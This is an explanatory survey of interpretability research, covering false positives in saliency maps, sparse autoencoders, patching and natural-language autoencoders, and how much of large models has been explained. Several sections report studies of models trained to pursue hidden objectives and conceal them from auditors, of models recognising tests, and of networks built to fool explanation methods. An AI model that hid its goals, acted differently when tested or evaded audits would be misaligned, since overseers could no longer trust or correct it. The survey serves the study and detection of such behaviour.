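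Two later papers defend some of the methods that failed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute the failures to the test images. Most had a single object in the middle, so a random network's map might highlight the same object as the correct map for a trained network. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one.

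*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method could ignore the network, draw random dots and get an excellent score, because two maps of random dots have almost nothing in common. The test can also penalise a faithful method. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after someone randomises the upper layers. Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured the effect on the network's output. By that measure, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, which reverses the earlier ranking.

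Randomisation therefore can't rank methods, but it can still show that an explanation is bad. Suppose the bank's attribution method gives the debt ratio a score of 0.6 in the loan network. If the method also gives it 0.6 in a copy of the network with random weights, the score isn't evidence of what the network learned.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features in a random network too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several random versions of each model. One version had the model's original weights from before training, and others had new random weights of about the same size as the trained ones. As a control, they used the trained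 model but replaced each token's numbers with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

The study scored the features by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words about debt". A model is then given passages with certain tokens marked, and judges from the description whether the marks show where the feature was active. In the largest model the study tested, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5, which is chance.

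| Measure | Trained model compared with random versions |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Often similar, especially in larger models |
| Accuracy of reconstructed activations | Broadly similar |
| Share of loss recovered | No useful comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the autoencoder |
| Variety of tokens that activate a feature | Higher in the trained model, and rising in later layers |

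The last measure is the entropy of a feature's activity across tokens. A feature that is active only on "debt" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens, including "debt", "owe" and "mortgage", has an entropy of 3 bits. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, even in late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

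This may be because language is already sparse, since any given word is missing from most sentences. A random network scrambles the numbers for "debt", but it applies the same random weights every time, so some of this sparsity survives. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random networks can make data sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

"This feature responds to the word 'debt'" may therefore be true of a feature in a random network. It misleads people only when someone offers it as evidence that the model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues don't deny that autoencoders may find more in trained models. Random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one by their interpretability scores. But a good score for a large model means little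 unless the researchers also report the score for a random version of it.

### Examples that suggest the wrong concept

Naming a neuron or feature after the inputs that activate it most can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on neurons in Google's language model BERT, using several collections of text. Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection, but the meaning differed from one collection to another.

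| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, others contained those that scored highest along a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of neurons), and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, so arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked about as meaningful as real neurons.

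Both annotators also found a pattern in 14 per cent of the random sets, and they disagreed about another 38 per cent. A single annotator therefore found a pattern in about a third of the random sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction will often resemble each other. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the ten furthest along the same direction are about songs in one collection and military history in another.

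Some directions did carry information, but mostly within one collection. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27 per cent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23 per cent in one set of Wikipedia passages, but for only 7 per cent in both collections.

Features from sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues describe a refusal feature that researchers had identified from chat conversations, but which failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text. If the bank's engineers name a feature "high debt" after reading mortgage applications, they should test the name on car loans and on letters that have nothing to do with borrowing. They should also look at examples that activate the feature moderately, because the ten that activate it most strongly may be unusual.

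### A patch that creates its own effect

Interventions seem safer, because they test what happens when someone changes the network. But a patch can produce the predicted effect through a route that the network doesn't normally use. This can happen when researchers patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, and leave the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to work through by hand. It has three hidden units and simply copies its input x to its output y:

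hidden units = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit can't affect the output, because its outgoing weight is 0. The second could, but its activation is always 0. Only the third passes the input to the output. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from a run on the input 5. If she patches the third unit, the hidden units become (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5, as expected.

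Now suppose she patches along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and the second is the same in both. A patch along this direction must change both units by the same amount, so it adds 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, even though the first unit has no influence on the output and the second never varies in normal use.

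Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Anna and Tom. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents which name came first. They ran one search in a layer of ordinary neurons that earlier research had found to contribute very little to the task, and another in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer revises. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 per cent means no preference was left on average, and how often the model switched to the wrong name.

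| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer of neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer, yet patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the model's preference. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next set of weights cancels out, like the first unit in the small network, so removing it should hardly change the effect of a patch. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the layer of neurons, but most of the effect remained in the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as a real part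 of the mechanism.

They think the same effect could explain other researchers' finding that editing the weights in one layer of a language model can change a fact even when that layer doesn't seem to store it. The edit may open a new route instead of changing the old one, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent things. They apply the check to the third unit of the small network, which obviously carries the signal. When they remove its disconnected part, the output after the patch is 1.8 instead of 5, so a genuine direction fails the check.

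That figure depends on scale. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues use the shortened version, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1. With the shortened direction rescaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the misleading direction. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two in the small network, because it rejects both without rescaling and accepts both with it.

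The result for GPT-2 is more important, but Wu and colleagues also find it weak. The direction in the layer of neurons switched at most 4.2 per cent of answers, in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of them right, so they would say the search had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of the model carry this signal, so one part that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely switches the answer on its own.

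A successful patch doesn't prove that the network normally uses the patched direction. The experimenter also needs to check that this direction varies during ordinary runs, and that the patched activations resemble ones the network produces by itself.

### Several explanations with the same score

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. In the small network, a patch along either direction gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so two explanations that locate the signal in different places both score 100 per cent. Makelov and colleagues concede that calling one of them genuine is artificial in this case, because describing the hidden units with different axes swaps their roles. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies its input in two different ways.

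Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations of a network's mechanism are identifiable in this sense. Suppose part of the loan network flags an application when the form and the letter disagree about whether the applicant has a job. It might do this in either of two ways:

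- It works out whether at least one document mentions a job and whether both do, then flags the application if the first is true and the second is false.
- It works out whether only the form mentions a job and whether only the letter does, then flags the application if either is true.

Both descriptions predict the correct output in all four possible cases, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them. An investigator has to look for the intermediate steps inside the network, for instance by patching the activation that supposedly represents "both documents mention a job". But a large network has a huge number of directions, and a search might find a matching direction for each description.

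Researchers also tend to test very few explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have proposed candidate algorithms by hand, although the number of possible algorithms is vast. A high score shows only that an explanation did better than the alternatives someone thought of. The score usually comes from a random sample of input pairs, because there are too many to test them all. An explanation that is wrong about one pair in 1,000 has about a 61 per cent chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of being right about all 500 pairs in a random sample.

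A later paper by Méloux and colleagues on "dead salmons" treats explaining a network as statistical inference. In this view, a circuit is an estimate from limited data, and researchers should report how uncertain it is. "Dead salmons" refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because the researchers hadn't corrected for the number of places they looked.

The bank's engineers should search as hard for a rival explanation as they did for their own, and then look for an experiment for which the two predict different results. If they can't find one, they should report both explanations. Lee and colleagues warn that when several features seem to influence the same behaviour, there is often no principled way to identify the true cause. The applicant may still be able to act without knowing which explanation is right, for example if both imply that adding her job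 to the letter would remove the flag.

### Networks built to deceive

A company with something to hide can also design its model to pass the test. LIME relies on altered copies of the input, as does SHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values. These copies tend to be unrealistic, such as one describing an applicant who is 19, has held the same job for 25 years and has no income.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this. Suppose the bank wants to refuse people from certain neighbourhoods. It could train one model to tell real applications from altered copies, then use a second to decide the real applications by postcode and a third to decide the altered copies by debt ratio. Nearly all the answers LIME uses then come from the third model, so LIME reports that the debt ratio matters and the postcode doesn't, which is true for the altered copies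 but false for the real applications.

Other methods are vulnerable too. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which researchers manipulated saliency maps, and Makelov and colleagues cite one in which researchers built a circuit into a trained network to fool interpretability methods.

An investigator can catch the trick by making changes that the first model can't recognise. For example, she could take real applications and change only the postcode, to one where incomes are similar. If decisions change, the reported explanation is wrong. She should choose these applications after the bank can no longer change the model, and keep them secret from the bank until she has the results.

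### Experts as judges

Even experienced loan officers at a bank might not notice a false explanation. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, in which a person who already believes that the bird in an image is what matters will take highlighted edges of the bird as confirmation. They add that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one.

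Experts can also lose trust in an explanation for bad reasons. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, tested this with sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. The sonographers estimated the age of a fetus first from an image alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with the model's explanation as well. The model was designed to be interpretable and explained its estimates by comparing the image with stored examples.

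Nicolson found that explanations can reduce both trust and performance if they don't match how users reach a decision, although people generally assume that explanations increase trust. The sonographers in the study also disagreed about whether the explanations were useful.

This is a problem even if every explanation is faithful. A model may estimate the age correctly from a feature that sonographers never look at, and an accurate explanation could make them reject a good estimate. They would presumably also be more likely to trust a false explanation that matched their own reasoning, although this experiment doesn't establish that. Nicolson therefore measured reliance as well as reported trust. A user relies on a model too much if she follows it when it is wrong, and too little if she ignores it when it is right. Asking her whether she found the explanation convincing can't detect either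 mistake.

When people have to judge explanations, the BERT experiment suggests mixing in fake ones as a precaution. If loan officers find a meaningful pattern in a third of the random sets, the bank can judge how far to trust their approval of the other explanations.

### Controls for a single claim

Suppose the bank's engineers believe that one feature in their loan model stands for grandchildren and makes the model more likely to refuse. Each of the errors above could produce this belief, so they need several controls:

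1. **A stated hypothesis.** Before running the experiment, they write down which feature they mean, what they will do to it, and what result would prove them wrong. For example, they might predict that removing the feature will turn at least 60 of 100 chosen refusals into approvals.
2. **A null model.** They repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. They also remove random directions of the same size from the real network, to see how many refusals change anyway.
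3. **Held-out inputs.** They test the feature on letters that they didn't use to find or name it, including letters from another branch and letters that mention grandparents or nephews.
4. **A simple baseline.** They compare the feature with a search for the word "grandchildren". If the search predicts the model's decisions just as well, the feature has added nothing to their ability to predict them.
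5. **Alternative explanations.** They test whether the feature stands for age, family or long letters, using letters in which these don't occur together.

The first control matters more when there are many features to choose from. Suppose a test wrongly approves 5 per cent of features that have nothing to do with grandchildren. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, about 205 would pass by chance. An engineer who tried them all and reported only the best would have an impressive result even if no feature for grandchildren existed. If she had named one feature in advance, the chance of being misled this way would be 5 per cent. She can still search the whole dictionary if she then tests the best feature on new letters.

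The prediction should also include what will stay the same. Lee and colleagues point out that many features affect several behaviours, and that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs. If removing the feature also changes the model's decisions on letters that don't mention a family, "grandchildren" is the wrong name for it, even if all 100 of the chosen refusals became approvals.

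## How much of a modern model has been explained?

Researchers have explained some behaviours of large language models, usually for one prompt or one narrow task at a time, but nobody has explained an entire model. Published percentages can give a different impression because they might measure how accurately a tool reproduces a model's activations, or the share of prompts that researchers felt they understood, rather than how much of the model's behaviour anyone can explain.

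### Sparse autoencoders on large models

In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models already in public use. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes three autoencoders trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. One feature was active on mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the feature affected what the model wrote.

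One common measure of how much a dictionary captures is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders scored at least 0.65 at reconstructing Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, on a scale where always returning the mean activation scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The part they miss can include information the model is able to use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest autoencoder. Someone who searched that autoencoder for one of the missing boroughs might have wrongly concluded that the model had no information about it.

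OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The autoencoder therefore lost much of what makes GPT-4 better than a weaker model. Even an accurate reconstruction wouldn't show that the features reflect what the model learned, because autoencoders reconstruct the activations of networks with random weights about as well.

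An incomplete dictionary could still be useful, so in 2025 several teams compared autoencoder features with simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 datasets to compare probes trained on the features with probes trained on raw activations. They focused on cases where they thought features might help, such as when examples were scarce or wrongly labelled. The feature probes did better on some datasets, but not consistently.

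A team at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data, while probes that used sparse autoencoder features generalised worse. The team published these negative results and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested methods for detecting concepts and steering on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Steering means pushing a model's output towards a concept, for instance by adding a direction to its activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any other method tested. One of the best detectors subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task.

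Defenders of the method reply that these were the wrong tasks, because in all three comparisons the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues state their advice in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If the bank suspects that its loan model uses age, it can train a probe for age. But engineers who don't know why the model refuses certain people don't know what to train a probe for. They could instead compare the features active on refused and approved letters and notice one for grandchildren.

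This is a good reason to keep using the tool to generate ideas. It doesn't show that the engineers would have missed the grandchildren if they had just read the letters, so a claim of discovery also needs a comparison with simpler methods. Some researchers continue to develop the technique, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a version that works on averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

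### Tracing a single answer

A dictionary lists a model's features but doesn't show how the model combines them to reach an answer. Researchers at Anthropic tried to supply those connections with attribution graphs, which they introduced in *Circuit Tracing* in 2025. They build a graph for one prompt at a time:

1. They train a substitute for the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that consist of ordinary neurons. This substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the MLPs' output with a small number of active features.
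2. They run the prompt with the substitute in place, reuse the attention weights from the original model, and add a correction wherever the substitute gets the output wrong.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Fixing the attention weights makes these contributions add up. If a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit adds 0.3 to the logit for "Austin", the feature contributes 0.6.
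4. They drop the weak connections, group similar features and name the groups.

The standard example is a question to Claude Haiku 3.5 about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answers "Austin". The Texas step is only a hypothesis, because the model might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. To test it, the researchers replaced the Texas feature in the original model with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

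Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call this kind of intervention the best available standard because the original model's answer could have refuted the explanation. They add that the features still come from the substitute, so the test reduces but does not eliminate the risk of describing the wrong network.

Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. They also said that their published examples were successes, and that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

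The graphs take the attention weights as given, so a graph for the refused loan applicant might connect her grandchildren to the refusal without explaining why the model attended to the sentence about them. The corrections in step 2 are part of the calculation, but nobody knows what they represent. Since each graph covers one prompt and takes a lot of human work, the bank would have to pay for a new analysis at the next refusal.

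### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers built these substitutes because they believed ordinary neurons were too tangled to give small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that belief on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next word should be "does", not "do".

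They kept the neurons with the highest attributions and measured the circuit's faithfulness by replacing all other MLP activations with averages. They then ablated only the circuit, a test they call completeness, though Wang and colleagues use that name for a different test. A perfect circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the second. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both, making it about as small as one made of autoencoder features.

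Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers often used the outputs of an MLP, in which the layer's last set of weights has already mixed its neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method closed the remaining gap. Neurons are also the model's real parts, so using them leaves no reconstruction error.

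Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of these neurons, so 200 is less than 0.05 per cent of them. The circuit covers four sentence templates, and the researchers tested it on 40 held-out pairs of sentences per template. They also reproduced the Dallas example with small groups of neurons in a chat version of the model, and could steer its answer. But even a small circuit may be hard to read, because its neurons may still be polysemantic.

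Autoencoder features can do badly on the same kind of task. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-2 in which researchers copied the strengths of five features from a sentence that calls for a different verb into 512 test prompts. This never changed the model's preferred verb when they used a standard autoencoder, and changed it in 9 per cent of prompts when they used the best of the modified versions. The experiment doesn't contradict the comparison on Llama, because five features may be too few and GPT-2 is a much weaker model.

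### Searching for a planted objective

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the behaviour they wanted to explain. A blind audit tests whether interpretability tools help people find a problem they don't know about. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

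Four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The result shows that access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model.

A later study by Bricken and colleagues gave the same job to AI agents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that those agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one that wasn't. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. That would help little if the bank's model had a hidden rule that no document described.

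Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested more tools on more models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, so the models rarely confessed when asked. An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

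| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unfinished texts for the model to continue, written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Openings for the model's own answers, written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

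The three best tools all work without access to the model's internals. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which turns intermediate activations directly into word predictions, gave much benefit on any type of model. Tools that use the internals did raise the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of models, in which the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents and used the weaker method of training against confessions. The rate hardly changed on models that had learned from example conversations, and these tools often made the agent worse on models trained against confessions with the stronger method.

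Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the audit. Agents sometimes used a tool too little, failed to pick out the relevant results, or saw them but didn't form the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools, so the low scores partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that ran the audits. But a company that advertises only how a tool performs on its own hasn't shown that the tool would help an auditor.

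### Describing activations in English

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the dictionary of features with ordinary text. An NLA uses two altered copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. Training rewards the pair when the estimate is close to the original.

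That reward does not require the description to be readable, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another Claude model, and then penalised it for moving too far from that style. Without this initial training, some descriptions turned into gibberish even as the reconstruction improved. The descriptions' fluency is therefore not evidence that they are true.

The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations at one layer of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.6. In one test of the descriptions, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended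 the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. When they replaced the activation outright, the model didn't change its rhyme.

In a more practical case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples were separate evidence for the lead the NLA had provided.

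The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than isolated ones. Training didn't reduce the rate of false statements. Readers can check quotations against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way.

This matters most for claims about what a model thinks of its situation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions indicated that Claude recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered the model towards or away from thinking about tests. Šekrst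 and Geld accept that the activations track the difference between tests and real use. But the results would be the same if the activations tracked only how artificial a prompt looked, so they don't establish that the model believes it is in a test.

They object more broadly that reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for explaining what it does. Suppose the bank's loan model always has a certain activation when a letter mentions grandchildren. The reconstructor might be able to find that activation from the sentence "The model is refusing because of the grandchildren", even if no later layer uses the activation. The sentence would then score highly while giving a false reason for the refusal.

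### What the descriptions add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden interest in reward models and tested whether an AI agent could find that motive without any training data. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of audits, while agents without one succeeded in under 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. This is a real improvement on a hard task, though the agents still failed in more than five out of six audits. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA for a layer about halfway through the model mentioned reward models, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them.

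The same tools did not help with a different kind of prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviour from models' replies to real users and edited the prompts to test what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, it made the mistake in one of 30 attempts, so the familiar names had apparently caused the error.

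An AI agent then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with a sparse autoencoder, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations) than with the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both what the researchers had edited and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that worked.

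The test didn't allow the agent to intervene on the model, so it didn't evaluate patching or the kind of experiment that confirmed the Texas step. It also doesn't rule out that tools could find hidden motives that don't show up in a conversation. But the applicant needs to know whether changing her letter would change the decision, and the bank could answer that better by editing the letter and running the model again.

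*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a task on which the descriptions did add information. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, identified the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text. Its activations therefore contained information that was missing from its direct answers. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was far better at identifying the period and the language, so an investigator with a stronger model might not need the NLA.

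They also tracked their NLAs through training, and all the scores rose for about the first fifth of it. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods the model had used to solve maths problems. Šekrst and Geld describe this gap between reconstruction and explanation. Briefly rewarding true statements at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but when Bazzani and Mossing used that reward throughout, the descriptions became vague.

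The bank might not have to start again after every update. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA loses little reconstruction accuracy when applied to a lightly retrained version of the same model. The bank would still need to test again whether the NLA's descriptions are true.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published another way of reading activations, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. For each layer, they calculate

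J = average of (change in the final activation ÷ small change in this layer's activation)

over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word. The average is important because it picks out words the model is generally ready to say after such an activation, including ones it doesn't go on to say in this text.

In one demonstration, the researchers asked a model to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. Neither number appeared in the prompt or the output.

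To test causation, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "soccer", but when they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it answered "rugby". Across 14 such categories, the swap moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

They then split a concept's whole representation into two parts, one consisting of a few of the lens's directions and the other containing everything else.

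| What they swapped | Share of the concept's variance | New word reached the top five |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | Not applicable | 88% |
| The part the lens captures | 6–7% | 59% |
| The rest | About 93% | 5% |

The part with very little of the variance almost entirely determined what the model reported. Even the 5 per cent fell to zero when the researchers stopped the rest from affecting the lens's directions in later layers. Any figure for variance in this field could therefore mislead, because an autoencoder that explains 65 per cent of the variance could miss the part that determines the answer, and one that explains 10 per cent could contain it.

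The researchers acknowledge that a strong effect on a one-word answer is partly to be expected, because they chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. The lens also works only for concepts that fit in one token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model. If the lens showed "elderly" while the loan model processed the applicant's letter, the bank would still need an ablation to tell whether the refusal depended on that concept. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can at least try the method.

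### The figures together

The table collects the main results. They can't be added up or ranked, because each has a different denominator.

| Method and model | What researchers explained | Coverage | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, Claude 3 Sonnet | Activations at one layer | Features for about 60% of London boroughs | At least 65% of variance |
| Sparse autoencoder, GPT-4 | Activations at one layer | General text | Predictions as good as those of a model with a tenth of the training compute |
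| Attribution graphs, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Single answers | About a quarter of the prompts tried | Researchers' own judgement |
| Neuron circuit, Llama 3.1 8B | Subject–verb agreement | Four sentence templates | Nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons |
| Audits with various tools, Llama 3.3 70B | 14 planted behaviours | 56 models | 35.5% success with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool, which doesn't use internals |
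| NLAs, three Claude models | Activations at one layer | General text | 60–80% of variance |
| Audits with an NLA, altered Claude Haiku 3.5 | One planted motive | One model | 12–15% success, against under 3% without |
| Three tools that read activations, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B | Effects of editing a prompt | Odd behaviour, mostly from real conversations | No gain over reading the conversation |
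| Jacobian lens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Words the model is ready to say | At most 10% of the variance in activations | 88% of swaps put the new word in the top five |

The neuron circuit scores highest for faithfulness but has some of the narrowest coverage. The methods that apply to any text have only been shown to reproduce activations or suggest hypotheses. Counting labelled neurons would measure something else, since a label can fit a neuron without explaining anything the model does.

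### Pragmatic interpretability or full reverse engineering

Some researchers have responded to this record by changing their goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They recommend starting from a specific safety problem, choosing a task where success can be measured, and trying the simplest method first. For example, researchers don't need a sparse autoencoder if they can solve the problem by prompting the model or reading its chain of thought.

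At the bank, this would mean first asking whether the model discriminates by age, then editing ages and family details in real applications, and using probes and ablation only if the edits didn't give a clear answer. The 2025 comparisons support this order, as do the audits in which the best tools needed no access to the model's internals.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued the opposite the same year in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding the mechanism is most valuable when several explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and one that is honest only during tests would give the same answers in every test, but they would differ internally. He also thinks the field is making progress, because researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing them more strictly.

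The two sides disagree more about which future problems will matter than about the results so far. A pragmatic researcher can reply that a probe might distinguish the two models without a full account of either. But training the probe requires examples of models that behave well only in tests, and these may be hard to recognise. Gao's side has to explain why methods that work for subject–verb agreement would extend to something as complicated as honesty, when even the best circuits cover only a few kinds of sentence.

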